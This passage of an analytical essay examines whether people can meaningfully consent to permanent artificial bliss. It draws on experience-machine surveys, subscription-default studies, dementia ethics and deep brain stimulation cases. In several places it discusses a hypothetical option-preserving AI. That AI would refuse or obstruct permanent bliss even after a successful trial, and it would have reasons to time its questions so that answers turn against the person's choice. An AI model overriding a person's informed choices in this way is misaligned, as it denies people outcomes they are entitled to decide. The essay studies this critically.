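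Nobody can work out the false-approval rate from a clinic's records, either. Suppose 92.5% of people at a clinic approve after a trial. Bliss might be good for 97% of the people who try it, with false approval rare, as in the first row of the table. Or it might be good for only half of them, with nearly everyone approving anyway, as in the third row. The records would be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would need a way to judge whether bliss was good for a person without relying on her approval at the end of the trial.

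### Why people may prefer wherever they already are

A trial also makes bliss the present arrangement, so people may favour it for reasons unrelated to its merits. Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people decisions in which either one option or none was presented as the existing arrangement, and people leaned towards the existing one. In some of their experiments, the person's own first choice became the status quo for the next decision, which is roughly the position of someone at the end of a trial. Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the decisions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each and found strong support for the bias in three.

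Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes two studies in which people tended to prefer what they already had. In one, experimenters gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about one in ten accepted a free swap. In the other, electricity customers had either an expensive, reliable service or a cheaper one with more power cuts. When they were shown six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one marked as their own, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. Weijers allows that other explanations are possible. For instance, a household used to power cuts may have learned that they aren't so bad, in which case its preference would rest on knowledge.

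Philosophers have looked for the same bias in people's answers about Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one scenario each. Some read Nozick's original scenario, and others read about a stranger named Boris. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them permanently, and the students had to say which would be best for him. Weijers made Boris a stranger and split his life evenly so that neither life would count as the status quo.

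Nozick asked whether people would plug into an experience machine. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked whether they would leave one. In his scenario, quoted in Ross's student essay *A Response to The Experience Machine* (2022), a Mr Smith rings the doorbell one Saturday morning and explains that, because of a mix-up, the reader's whole life so far has taken place in an experience machine. The reader can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to real life. The participants were American undergraduates who had not studied philosophy. One group read nothing about their real life, another read that they were prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and a third read that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results for these groups. In a follow-up, De Brigard told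 students only that life outside was "not at all like" the life they knew.

Two later surveys recruited people online. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but made his two possible futures equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered respondents a permanent place in a machine and told them they had already tried one and found it far more enjoyable than ordinary life. In a second version, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

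| Survey | Situation | Respondents | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2014 | Nozick's scenario | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers, 2014 | Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 online | 10% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, nothing known of life outside | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, prison outside | 24 students | 87% |
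| De Brigard | Already inside, wealth in Monaco outside | 24 students | 50% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, a very different life outside | Students | 59% |
| Weijers, 2018 | Has tried the machine before | 140 online | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 online | 68% |

De Brigard's students were much readier to stay in the machine than Weijers's students were to enter it, as status quo bias would predict. But Weijers says nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the samples. The answers also depended heavily on what life outside the machine was like. Summaries sometimes give only the 13% who would leave, a figure that comes from students who thought they would be leaving for prison. When students knew nothing about the life outside, a small majority chose to go back to it. The prospect of wealth in Monaco attracted no more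 students than having no information did, though the difference between those two groups amounts to one student.

De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they have been living, real or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence, and the difference matters for a trial. A woman who stays out because she fears the unknown has less to fear after a week inside, so if she then decides to stay, she has learned something. But a woman who simply favours her current situation could make the same switch without learning anything. An observer who saw only the initial refusal and the later decision to stay could not tell the two cases apart.

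In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), Basil Smith suggests more charitably that De Brigard's students may have wanted to keep their friends and homes, which he thinks is perfectly reasonable. When he put a similar question to a more varied group from two countries, stressing that they would have to start afresh outside, 71% chose to stay. The last two rows of the table also support him, since the share who would enter rose by 26 points when family and friends were no longer waiting outside. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that people don't want to lose the experience of their existing relationships, whether or not we call this a bias. If so, a person on a long trial would grow attached to the company inside, even if it was simulated, while her friends outside got used to managing without her.

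When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Rowland argues that many people value reality for its own sake but will give it up for enough pleasure. That would also explain why many more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. Critics point out that respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 gave an explanation like that. If Rowland is right, a trial can show a person how much pleasure is on offer, but she must still decide how much she values reality.

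All these scenarios involve a machine that replaces the world, whereas an implant that produced pleasure directly might leave a person's perceptions as they were. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that produces the pleasure. They found that 29% of respondents would use the machine and 53% would take the pill. The two questions probably differed for respondents because someone on the pill still lives among real people, but the pill is closer to wireheading than the machine is. A trial of wireheading would therefore attract more volunteers than a trial of the machine, and they would lose less contact with their own lives.

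### What imagined choices cannot show

No one in the table's situations decides whether to take a trial. This goes back to Nozick, who in 1989 narrowed the question to "not whether to try the machine temporarily" but whether to enter it for life. He excluded trials because he wanted to compare two whole lives, and a visit would have let people enjoy the machine without giving up reality. His refusal of the machine for life therefore does not support an AI's decision to refuse someone a week in it.

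Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine makes people forget that they have entered it. Someone on a trial wouldn't know she was on one, so she couldn't assess it until she came out, and then only if she remembered both lives.

People's answers to imaginary cases can also be unreliable. About a third of those who rejected the machine in Weijers's 2014 survey seemed to ignore the conditions of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Training in philosophy doesn't prevent this. In a comparison by Löhr (2018), cited in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, such failures affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the machine. These failures strengthen the case for a trial, since they suggest that even experts are bad at judging such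 a state from a description.

Smith's more general objection is that people filling in a questionnaire don't face the choice and can't adopt the state of mind of someone who does. Defenders of the surveys reply that distance from the choice may make people more rational about it. That is a good answer if the aim is to find out what is valuable, but it doesn't help predict what people would do after a real week of bliss, with the feeling still fresh. Weijers's 2018 respondents come closest to that position, but they were only told that they had tried the machine. If Paul is right, being told this couldn't teach them what a real trial would have.

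### Choosing the terms of a trial

A longer trial reveals more about how bliss holds up over time, but it also gives bliss longer to become normal. Even ten years would not show a person what permanence is like, because she would still be due to come out. An option-preserving AI would have its own reason to prefer short trials. In the junction example, by Heitzig and Potham's measure with a discount of 0.99 per step, a person at the junction has 3.14 bits. If she is starting a trial that returns her there after ten steps, she has 3.04. If the trial lasts a hundred steps, she starts with only 1.13, even though her return is certain.

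The state in which she decides probably matters more than the length of the trial. If the AI asks her while she is still in bliss, the feeling she is judging also influences her answer. The AI could instead ask her after returning her to her baseline state, with the bliss switched off and its short-term after-effects gone. Some people for whom bliss would be good might then say no, perhaps because they remembered it poorly. Suppose that at baseline 80% of those people approve, along with 20% of the people it would be bad for. That is fewer correct approvals than the 95% given during bliss, but a yes at baseline raises the probability that bliss would be good for her from 50% to 80%, while a yes during bliss might have raised it to only 51%.

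A person who has left bliss can decide in her baseline state only if she waits first. Right after leaving, she may feel flat or miserable and ask to go back for relief. But if she waits much longer than it takes for this to pass, her memory of bliss will fade and ordinary life will be the status quo again, so status quo bias will work against bliss. The Boris survey suggests avoiding this by alternating equal stretches of bliss and ordinary life before she decides. When Weijers described a stranger without the even split, support for the machine was 12 points lower. But alternation takes a long time, and some people would hate it. Among those who rejected Nozick's 1974 machine, which has a break every two years, 9% gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to keep coming out.

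Testimony can supply some of what a newcomer's own trial leaves out, especially about long stays, if it comes from the right people. Suppose a thousand people spend five years in bliss and 900 then choose to remain. The 100 who leave can describe it from their baseline state, but they are the people who wanted to leave, and those whom bliss changed most are probably still inside. A rule that brought all thousand home for a few months before they decided would let every one of them testify. Even then, a newcomer should ask who had volunteered. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept the machine, though he warned that he had tested many factors without correcting for their number. If the same held for real trials, much of the testimony would come from people comparing bliss with an unusually bleak life, so it would be a poor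 guide for someone who was content.

All these terms influence her answer, so whoever sets them has some control over it. An AI that counted sealed bliss as a loss would have a reason to ask her late, after the memory had faded, and to make her life at home as attractive as possible in the meantime. The improvements at home would at least benefit her. A company that sold bliss would have a reason to ask her on the last evening of the trial. She could protect herself against both by settling the length, the wait and the wording of the question before she went in.

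Suppose that she does all this and, three months after coming home, still wants bliss for the rest of her life. The objection that she doesn't know what she is asking for is now much weaker. But Heitzig and Potham's AI has no way to record that she liked the trial, so it still scores her options after permanent entry at 0 bits. The variant that learns a person's goals could take her answer into account, but it would have to judge for itself how much weight to give her approval. For the first AI, a successful trial sharpens the conflict, because the person it would try to stop is much better informed than when she first asked.

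## Periodic re-consent and the state in which people are asked

Under periodic re-consent, this woman could choose bliss for a fixed term and ask for another when it ended. She would never need to make the lifelong choice that the AI has a reason to block. But she would make every decision after the first having lived in bliss, and her answer could depend heavily on how and when the AI asked.

### Terms of two years and of ten

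The idea of periodic re-consent goes back to Nozick's 1974 experience machine. Every two years the user spends "ten minutes or ten hours out of the tank", and between breaks she does not know she is in a tank.

Nozick included the break so that people could choose their programmes, and he doesn't present it as a chance to leave. The user has to say what she would like next, which assumes that she will go back in. She could presumably refuse, but someone busy choosing her next experiences might never consider it. Ten minutes, about a hundred-thousandth of the time she has just spent inside, is also very little time to think about the rest of one's life.

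The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene wrote a version in which the person is asked whether to leave. A man wakes in a white room, where a woman tells him that the year is 2659 and that the life he knows is a programme he selected some forty years ago. Her company interrupts its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied, and he chose to continue the last three times. If he continues again, he will forget the interruption and return to his friends, loved ones and projects. He may also end the programme for any reason.

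Greene wanted to expose status quo bias, since readers who would never enter a machine may prefer to stay in this one. His procedure is seriously flawed as a way of obtaining consent, because the man seems to have forgotten his life before the programme and so knows only one of the two lives he is choosing between. He will also forget whatever he works out in the white room, so he will start from nothing at the next interruption. He can tell from his three earlier decisions that he was satisfied, but he can't recall why, or whether he nearly left.

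Some people object to the breaks themselves, like the 9% of refusers in Weijers's 2014 survey who found the idea of coming out depressing. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* reports 66 refusals, so that is about six students. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* points out that a hedonist can legitimately refuse for this reason, because unhappiness during the breaks counts against a life in the machine. But this reason doesn't address Nozick's question of whether anything matters besides experience.

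The hedonist's objection is weak if the breaks are short. Suppose an hour of bliss is worth 10 and an hour of the break is worth −100. Ten hours out every two years would then reduce a possible total of about 175,000 by 1,100, or 0.6%, counting both the misery and the lost bliss. A user who doesn't know she is in a tank also can't dread the next break. Nozick dismissed the few moments of distress before a person plugs in as trivial beside a lifetime of bliss, and a hedonist could dismiss a ten-hour break for much the same reason.

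However, a person might need a month to recover from the after-effects and decide in her baseline state. She would then spend about 4% of her time outside bliss. If the whole month were as bad as the ten hours, the loss would rise to 46% of the total. The breaks that maximize her pleasure may therefore be too short for her to decide well.

### The terms of a review

A rule that people must be asked every two years whether they still consent doesn't specify who asks, what state they are in when asked, what they remember, how long they have to answer, or what happens if they say nothing.

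Whoever asks can influence the answer without lying. In Greene's white room, an employee of the company that runs the programme reminds the client that his loved ones will be there if he goes back, but doesn't mention anything he might enjoy outside. An option-preserving AI may not be neutral either, since in the junction example it preferred the participant to stay or to leave depending on how the world branched. It would be safer for the question to come from a person who gains nothing from either answer, in wording the participant approved before first going in.

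If bliss takes a week to wear off, someone who comes out for ten hours can't decide in her baseline state, however carefully the asker words the question. Nozick's user may therefore be choosing her next two years while she still feels the effects of the last two.

She also needs to remember ordinary life, bliss and her earlier reasons. A recording made at each review could remind her of those reasons and let her notice changes, for example if she missed her sister at the first review but didn't mention her at the fourth. She would still have to decide whether that change was a recovery or a loss.

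Heitzig and Potham's AI would have no reason to insist on asking a person in her baseline state. Its score doesn't change when she loses the wish to leave, so it would treat her exit as fully usable even if it asked her at the height of bliss. A designer who wants her to answer at baseline has to add that as a separate rule.

### Fifty years of reviews

A person who stays in bliss for fifty years, with a review every two years, has 25 reviews. If everyone has a 5% chance of leaving at each review, about 28% (0.95²⁵) will still be in bliss after the last one. If the chance is 0.1%, about 98% will be.

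The same people might leave 5% of the time at each review when asked at baseline, and 0.1% of the time when asked in bliss. The choice of state would then determine whether about 70 in every hundred were still in bliss after fifty years. Both figures are hypothetical, but even small differences in the chance of leaving add up over 25 reviews.

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of leaving at each review and that nobody's answer depends on her earlier ones. Suppose that 5% of people dislike bliss and leave at the first review, while the other 95% always stay. The first review gives the same result as before, but after fifty years 95% are still in bliss instead of 28%. Further reviews affect the outcome only if some people who choose to stay at one review would choose to leave at a later one.

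Some of those changes of mind will be mistakes. Suppose bliss is right for a woman, but at each two-yearly review she has a 5% chance of being in an unusually bleak mood and asking to leave. Over fifty years, she has a 72% chance of asking at least once. If her first refusal is final, she permanently loses a state she had good reason to choose. Consent to stay lasts only two years, so a refusal should be reversible too. If people like her could return, and half of those outside did so at each later review, about 91% would be in bliss in the long run.

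### When a treatment changes the person who judges it

Doctors already have to ask patients about treatments that affect their judgement. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. He had deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain, in his case to the subthalamic nucleus. Three years after the operation, the stimulation was causing a mania that a mood stabilizer did not relieve. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions.

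When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight returned, but he could no longer move well enough to leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and adequate movement. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks. His doctors considered him competent without stimulation and asked him to decide in that state. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed there, as he wished.

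This is close to a baseline review. The doctors restored the man's judgement, asked him about the state that would take it away, and accepted his answer. He chose the altered state, so asking people at baseline is not always a disguised way of refusing them. But he was choosing movement over confinement to bed, so the case is weak evidence of how many people would choose euphoria over an ordinary life. His baseline was also so bad that it may have left him little choice. A woman who comes out of bliss after twenty years to find no home and few friends would be in a similar position.

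The doctors' method also worked only because they could restore the man's judgement by changing the settings. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) retell the case in a discussion of how brain stimulation can affect a patient's identity, and add that his margin had shrunk as the disease progressed. Similarly, a review might work in a person's second year of bliss but fail in her twentieth, if switching off the bliss no longer restores the judgement she had when she entered.

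The dispute over prescribing heroin concerns people whose judgement doctors cannot restore by changing a setting. Clinics in several countries prescribe heroin to people for whom other treatments have failed, and researchers who test this treatment need the participants' consent. In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the philosopher Louis Charland argued that nobody should simply presume these people are competent to consent. In his view, dependence undermines their ability to refuse the drug and distorts the values they use to decide. If he is right, consent from someone who has spent ten years in bliss would be doubtful for the same reasons.

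Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006) that people are likely to be sober when they approach researchers, and so able to think clearly. They also argued that an outside influence makes a choice unfree only if a person can't resist it. They believe people can resist the desire for heroin, which they regard as a strong appetite like others. Edmund Henden (2013) accepted that dependent people can resist heroin, but thought it wrong to presume that their consent is voluntary, because their circumstances may distort their beliefs about what else is open to them.

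Foddy and Savulescu's first reply supports asking people about bliss at baseline, after any withdrawal has passed. Their second would count a yes given during bliss, as long as the person could have said no. Saying yes 999 times in a thousand doesn't show that someone couldn't have said no, since people say yes to breakfast about as often. A better test is whether people come out of bliss when they have a strong reason, such as a child's illness. Programmes that reward drug-free urine tests reduce drug use, which is some evidence that many dependent people can respond to a reason to abstain. If nobody in bliss ever came out for a strong reason, a reviewer should stop treating a yes given during bliss as consent.

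Henden's worry would remain even then. A woman who believes that nobody is waiting for her may choose freely between the options she thinks she has and still be wrong about them. Before each review, the reviewer could reduce this risk by finding out what her life outside would be like and telling her.

### Earlier and present selves

Suppose a person agrees to continue whenever asked in bliss but refuses whenever asked at baseline. Somebody has to decide which answer counts. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice for people with dementia.

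In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any later life-threatening illness. He distinguishes between experiential interests, which concern how life feels, and critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. Margo can still enjoy experiences, but on his account she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. He therefore concludes that her earlier decision keeps its authority, even though honouring it would end a life she enjoys.

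Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that carers should attend to Margo as she is now. She doubted that most people plan their lives around the sort of overall story Dworkin has in mind. She also pointed out that people who sign advance directives know little about what their later condition will be like, so they may be refusing a life that would suit them well.

Dworkin does not give earlier decisions priority over the present wishes of a competent person, who may always change her mind. On his view, a woman's present consent to bliss counts if she is still competent while in it. Otherwise the decision she made before she entered applies, and she may have asked for bliss for life. Dresser's approach also seems to favour continuing, since it looks to the woman's present interests and she enjoys the state she is in. The only objection would come from the woman at baseline,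 after the bliss has stopped.

The woman at baseline has a good claim to be heard. She can judge clearly and, if the review is done well, remembers both lives. But she isn't quite the person who entered, since she may be decades older and have different reasons for wanting to stay or leave. To ask her, someone must also first switch off the bliss, and the woman in bliss may object. Switching it off anyway overrides her present wish before anyone has asked the question. If the reviewer leaves her alone, the woman at baseline never gets to answer. Every review procedure therefore favors one of them over the other, even if it records both answers.

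A related argument concerns wishes that the treatment itself would create. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would replace a man's attachments to his spouse, friends, philosophy and mountain biking with new desires, and leave him more satisfied over his lifetime. One reply is that the new desires give him no reason to take the pill, because if he declines, they will never exist and so can't go unsatisfied. On that view, the contentment a woman would feel in bliss can't outweigh her present attachments before she enters. But by her first review, after two years inside, her wish to stay exists, and the same view counts it as a reason against waking her.

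She could settle the matter before she enters by agreeing that someone will bring her to baseline every two years, whatever she says at the time. Psychiatry has a close equivalent in the self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract. For example, a person with bipolar disorder writes while well that doctors should treat her in a future episode even if she then refuses. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

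Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments on self-binding directives from 565 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives and 12% rejected them. Among those who endorsed them, 89% explained that their thinking and decisions became distorted when they were ill. Those who objected cited practical problems and possible human rights violations, or said that their thinking during illness was also valid.

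These people knew both states from experience, unlike respondents who have only imagined an experience machine. Their support suggests that many people would accept an interruption they had arranged themselves. But most presumably answered while well, and a survey taken during manic episodes might have given a different result. Many had also seen their episodes end in debts or broken relationships. A woman in bliss may have suffered no such damage, so she has less reason to think that her earlier self knew better. Such a directive can bind her to a review, but it can't determine how much her answer at baseline should count against the life she was enjoying the day before.

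### If she says nothing

The reviewer also needs a rule for a person who doesn't answer. She stays in bliss if her consent renews automatically and leaves it if her consent expires. Subscription sellers face the same choice, and economists have measured its effects.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports an experiment with a large European newspaper. Between May and August 2018, about 1.39 million readers who reached its paywall saw one of several trial offers, chosen at random. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. The researchers followed subscriptions until April 2020.

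In the first months after the trial, readers offered automatic renewal spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed than readers offered automatic expiry. More than half of those whose subscriptions renewed automatically did not visit the site in the two weeks after the trial ended. The researchers estimate that almost half of subscribers were inert, meaning that when they wanted to cancel, they had an 85% chance of failing to do so in any given month. At that rate, 14% of inert subscribers who wanted to cancel would still be paying a year later.

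*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used card records from ten popular American subscription services to study what happened when a bank replaced a customer's payment card. Until then, a customer who did nothing stayed subscribed, but afterwards she usually had to enter her new card details or lose the service. The share of customers still subscribed fell by about 8 percentage points a month around the replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

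Periodic re-consent would resemble a card replacement at fixed intervals. Einav and colleagues modelled a rule that made customers choose actively every six months, and found that it would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earned from inattention. The rest would remain because customers would still be inattentive between choices. The calculation assumes that the rule would not change prices or who signs up. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models the length of a trial mainly as a way to influence how attentive customers are, and a company that sold bliss could choose its re-consent intervals for the same reason.

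The default would also matter to an option-preserving AI. Consider the junction example again, using Heitzig and Potham's measure and a discount of 0.99 per step. Suppose that a person in bliss can leave only at reviews, held every ten steps, and that when she has a goal outside, she fails to answer 85% of the time, like an inert subscriber. Her power at the start of a term is 3.04 bits if she goes home by default, the same as in a ten-step trial, and 2.0 bits if she stays in bliss by default. The AI would therefore have its own reason to prefer automatic expiry.

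Another argument for expiry doesn't depend on how the AI counts options. Someone the rule brings home by mistake will notice and can ask to go back, but someone it keeps in bliss by mistake may never notice. Miller and colleagues similarly assume that a reader who wants a newspaper will visit the site, see that her subscription has lapsed and renew it. In the card records, about a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more had returned by the end of the 25 months studied. The argument is weaker if coming home is painful or returning to bliss is difficult.

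Bliss may remove the wish to leave, though, and subscriptions are a poor guide to that problem. The newspaper study found little sign that subscribing made readers want the newspaper more, and most of the unwanted subscriptions came from people who still wanted to cancel but didn't. Automatic expiry would help the man who wants to see his daughter but can't act on the wish, but the woman who has stopped caring about anything outside would renew if the reviewer asked her while she was still in bliss.

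The newspaper experiment also suggests that the default would affect how many people entered bliss. Readers offered automatic renewal were 35% less likely to subscribe during the trial period, apparently because most inert readers knew that they might fail to cancel. The researchers estimate that only about 8% of inert subscribers did not foresee this. Over the whole period, including the 20 months after the trial, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23%. A 2023 draft by Miller and colleagues put the reduction at 10% over two years, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Fewer than three readers in a thousand subscribed during the trial period under any offer, which is another reason for caution in applying the result to a decision as serious as entering bliss.

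Still, if people thought about bliss in the same way, many who would stay out of a version that renewed automatically would enter one that ended unless they asked to continue. Based on the trial-period figures, automatic expiry would attract about one and a half times as many people. An AI that required automatic expiry to protect people's options would make each stay easier to end, but more people would probably be in bliss when they were asked at the first review.

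## What reversing a neural modification would require

When a person decides at a review to leave bliss and go home, switching off the equipment may take a second. By then, though, her brain may have adapted to it, and she may want different things. She will remember bliss unless someone prevents it, and the world will have changed while she was away. A designer who promises to reverse all this has to deal with the device, the brain's adaptation to it, the person's motives, her memories and her circumstances, and could succeed with one and fail with the others.

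Nobody has yet put a person into lasting bliss and brought them out again, so the nearest evidence comes from deep brain stimulation. This is the treatment that left the Dutch man with Parkinson's disease choosing between mania and confinement to bed. Doctors often call it reversible because they can turn the current down or off, and they contrast it with operations that destroy a small piece of brain tissue.

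### What "reversible" means for an implant

Devan Stahl and colleagues criticized this description, arguing that merely inserting an electrode can damage the brain irreparably. They said the law should put stimulation for psychiatric disorders under the same safeguards as other psychiatric brain surgery. Pugh (2019), in *No going back?*, accepts that the treatment isn't wholly reversible, but replies that, at least in the short term, many of its effects, good and bad, depend on the current and stop soon after it is turned off.

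Pugh also points out that people use "reversible" in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a change is reversible if it isn't permanent. In the strong sense, which he calls "full-blooded" reversibility, someone must also have some control over when it ends. A common cold is reversible only in the weak sense, because it goes away but the patient can't choose when.

Control matters to Pugh mainly because it lets patients keep making decisions. A patient who can turn off the current can reconsider as she learns what it does to her. If she accepted the risk of a side effect and then finds it unbearable, she can stop. If the treatment transforms her, in L. A. Paul's sense, she can find out what the new state is like without committing to it permanently.

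He doesn't claim that reversibility is always better for a patient's well-being. A permanent cure would be better than an equally good effect that depended on a device and its upkeep. *Exploring every ethical avenue*, a 2019 commentary, goes further and calls it paternalistic to stop well-informed adults with severe anorexia from choosing the tissue-destroying operation in approved research. The commentary comes from a group that offers the operation and has also run trials of stimulation. Someone who wanted permanent bliss could make the same complaint about an AI that offered only the reversible kind.

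Not all option-preserving AIs would take into account whether a person has the control that Pugh describes. Suppose the person in the junction example can't choose when to leave bliss, but at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of ending by itself. Her empowerment over two steps is only 0.3 bits, compared with 3.32 if she can leave at will, because nine times in ten she is still in bliss after the first step and nothing she does makes a difference. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her 3.05 bits, close to the 3.14 of ordinary life, so an AI that used it would have little objection to bliss that wore off at random.

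### The device and the brain

Surgeons can remove deep brain stimulation hardware. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose surgeons removed the first implant and put in another after the patient did not respond. The report counts this as part of the treatment's reversibility, but warns that a second operation has its own risks and suggests considering one only after 18 months without a response.

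Removing the electrodes doesn't restore the tissue. Post-mortem studies of people who had brain stimulation for movement disorders found a small amount of damage, including scarring by the brain's supporting cells. Pugh argues that a permanent mark matters only as much as its effect on the person's life. A scar from minor surgery and the loss of a limb are both permanent, but nobody would judge them alike. He finds little evidence that the damage from electrodes harms patients, but admits that the long-term data are limited.

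How fully the brain recovers from electrical stimulation seems to depend on how long the current was on. In 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg tested stimulation on a woman with severe depression, whose mood suddenly lifted. According to Lone Frank's *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* in Nautilus, the feeling vanished as soon as the current stopped. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) quotes an account of a reserved patient of the researcher José Delgado who began joking and singing loudly after brief stimulation. His euphoria lasted about ten minutes, and then he gradually became reserved again.

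Years of stimulation may have effects that outlast it. Diana Ruge and colleagues studied people with dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years. Some of the benefit persisted after stimulation stopped, and the researchers suggested that the brain had reorganized itself. An earlier study had found no such persistence after six months of stimulation. Pugh doesn't see this as a problem, because the lasting effect was beneficial and patients have years to stop before it sets in.

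Neither reassurance applies well to bliss. A woman who has spent four years in bliss has had plenty of time to stop, but she is also the person least likely to do so. Nobody knows whether the lasting effect would be good, such as a permanently brighter mood, or bad, such as a permanent indifference to everything else. Unexpected harms do occur. Two patients who had stimulation for chronic pain developed epilepsy for the first time.

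Recovery may also depend on where the electrode sits. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals used in obesity research one month after stimulation ended. In those with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, brain metabolism had changed in the same way whether or not the researchers had ever turned the current on, so the electrode's presence was probably responsible. Animals stimulated in the lateral hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger, showed little change in metabolism but had lower levels of molecules that the brain uses to rewire itself. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that a designer could promise recovery only for a particular site and length of stay, and there is no evidence about recovery after a stay of fifty years.

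### Tolerance and withdrawal

Some of the ways the brain adapts to artificial bliss make leaving it unpleasant. As tolerance develops, the same dose of a drug has less and less effect. In withdrawal, stopping the drug causes roughly the opposite of its effect, such as anxiety after a drug that calms. In *Wireheading Done Right*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) describes both as negative feedback that pulls people back to their usual level of happiness, and thinks that anyone who ignores it will become addicted.

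Suppose that ordinary life is worth 5 a day to a woman. Bliss starts at 10, but tolerance reduces it to 4. If she stops, she faces sixty days at −2 before ordinary life returns to 5. Over those sixty days she loses 360 compared with staying, and afterwards she gains only 1 a day, so she breaks even on day 420. If she looks less far ahead than that, she will stay in bliss even though ordinary life would be better for her in the long run.

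An AI that counted only options would give little weight to the misery of withdrawal. If the junction example had ten unavoidable steps of withdrawal between bliss and the junction, and she always left when she had a reason to, her power by Heitzig and Potham's measure would fall only from 3.27 bits to 3.02. The formula counts the delay to her goals but not her misery. If fear of withdrawal cut her chance of leaving to one in a hundred per step, her power would fall much further, to 1.48 bits. The AI would therefore have some reason to make withdrawal less frightening, perhaps by lowering the current over several weeks, though whether this would work for bliss is a guess.

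It is also unclear whether bliss from an electrode would cause tolerance at all. Gómez-Emilsson believes that direct stimulation of the nucleus accumbens avoids both tolerance and withdrawal. But Mayberg told Frank that anyone who stimulates the reward system will end up with patients who demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer disputes this. He stimulates a different part of the reward system and said that he had never seen even hypomania, a mild form of mania, in those patients. At worst, too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

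### Wanting bliss and liking it

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who could easily switch off her brain stimulator but couldn't leave it off. She had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain. She could set the current herself, and soon found that it gave her erotic sensations. Stimulation also weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities, and she had several episodes of a racing heart. At her worst, she still used it throughout the day, neglecting her family and her hygiene.

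Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes at length the original account of a woman who controlled her brain implant with a dial. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. At times she begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. By the end she had attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing. She might have tampered with the device because she had developed a tolerance, or because she wanted more stimulation.

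Work by the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues helps explain how someone can be so attached to a state that is making her miserable. They distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from wanting, the pull towards it. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, hold that different brain circuits produce the two. Wanting comes from large, robust systems that use dopamine. Liking, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), comes from a much smaller and more fragile circuit, with tiny "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify a pleasure such as sweetness. This may be why people have intense desires more often than intense pleasures.

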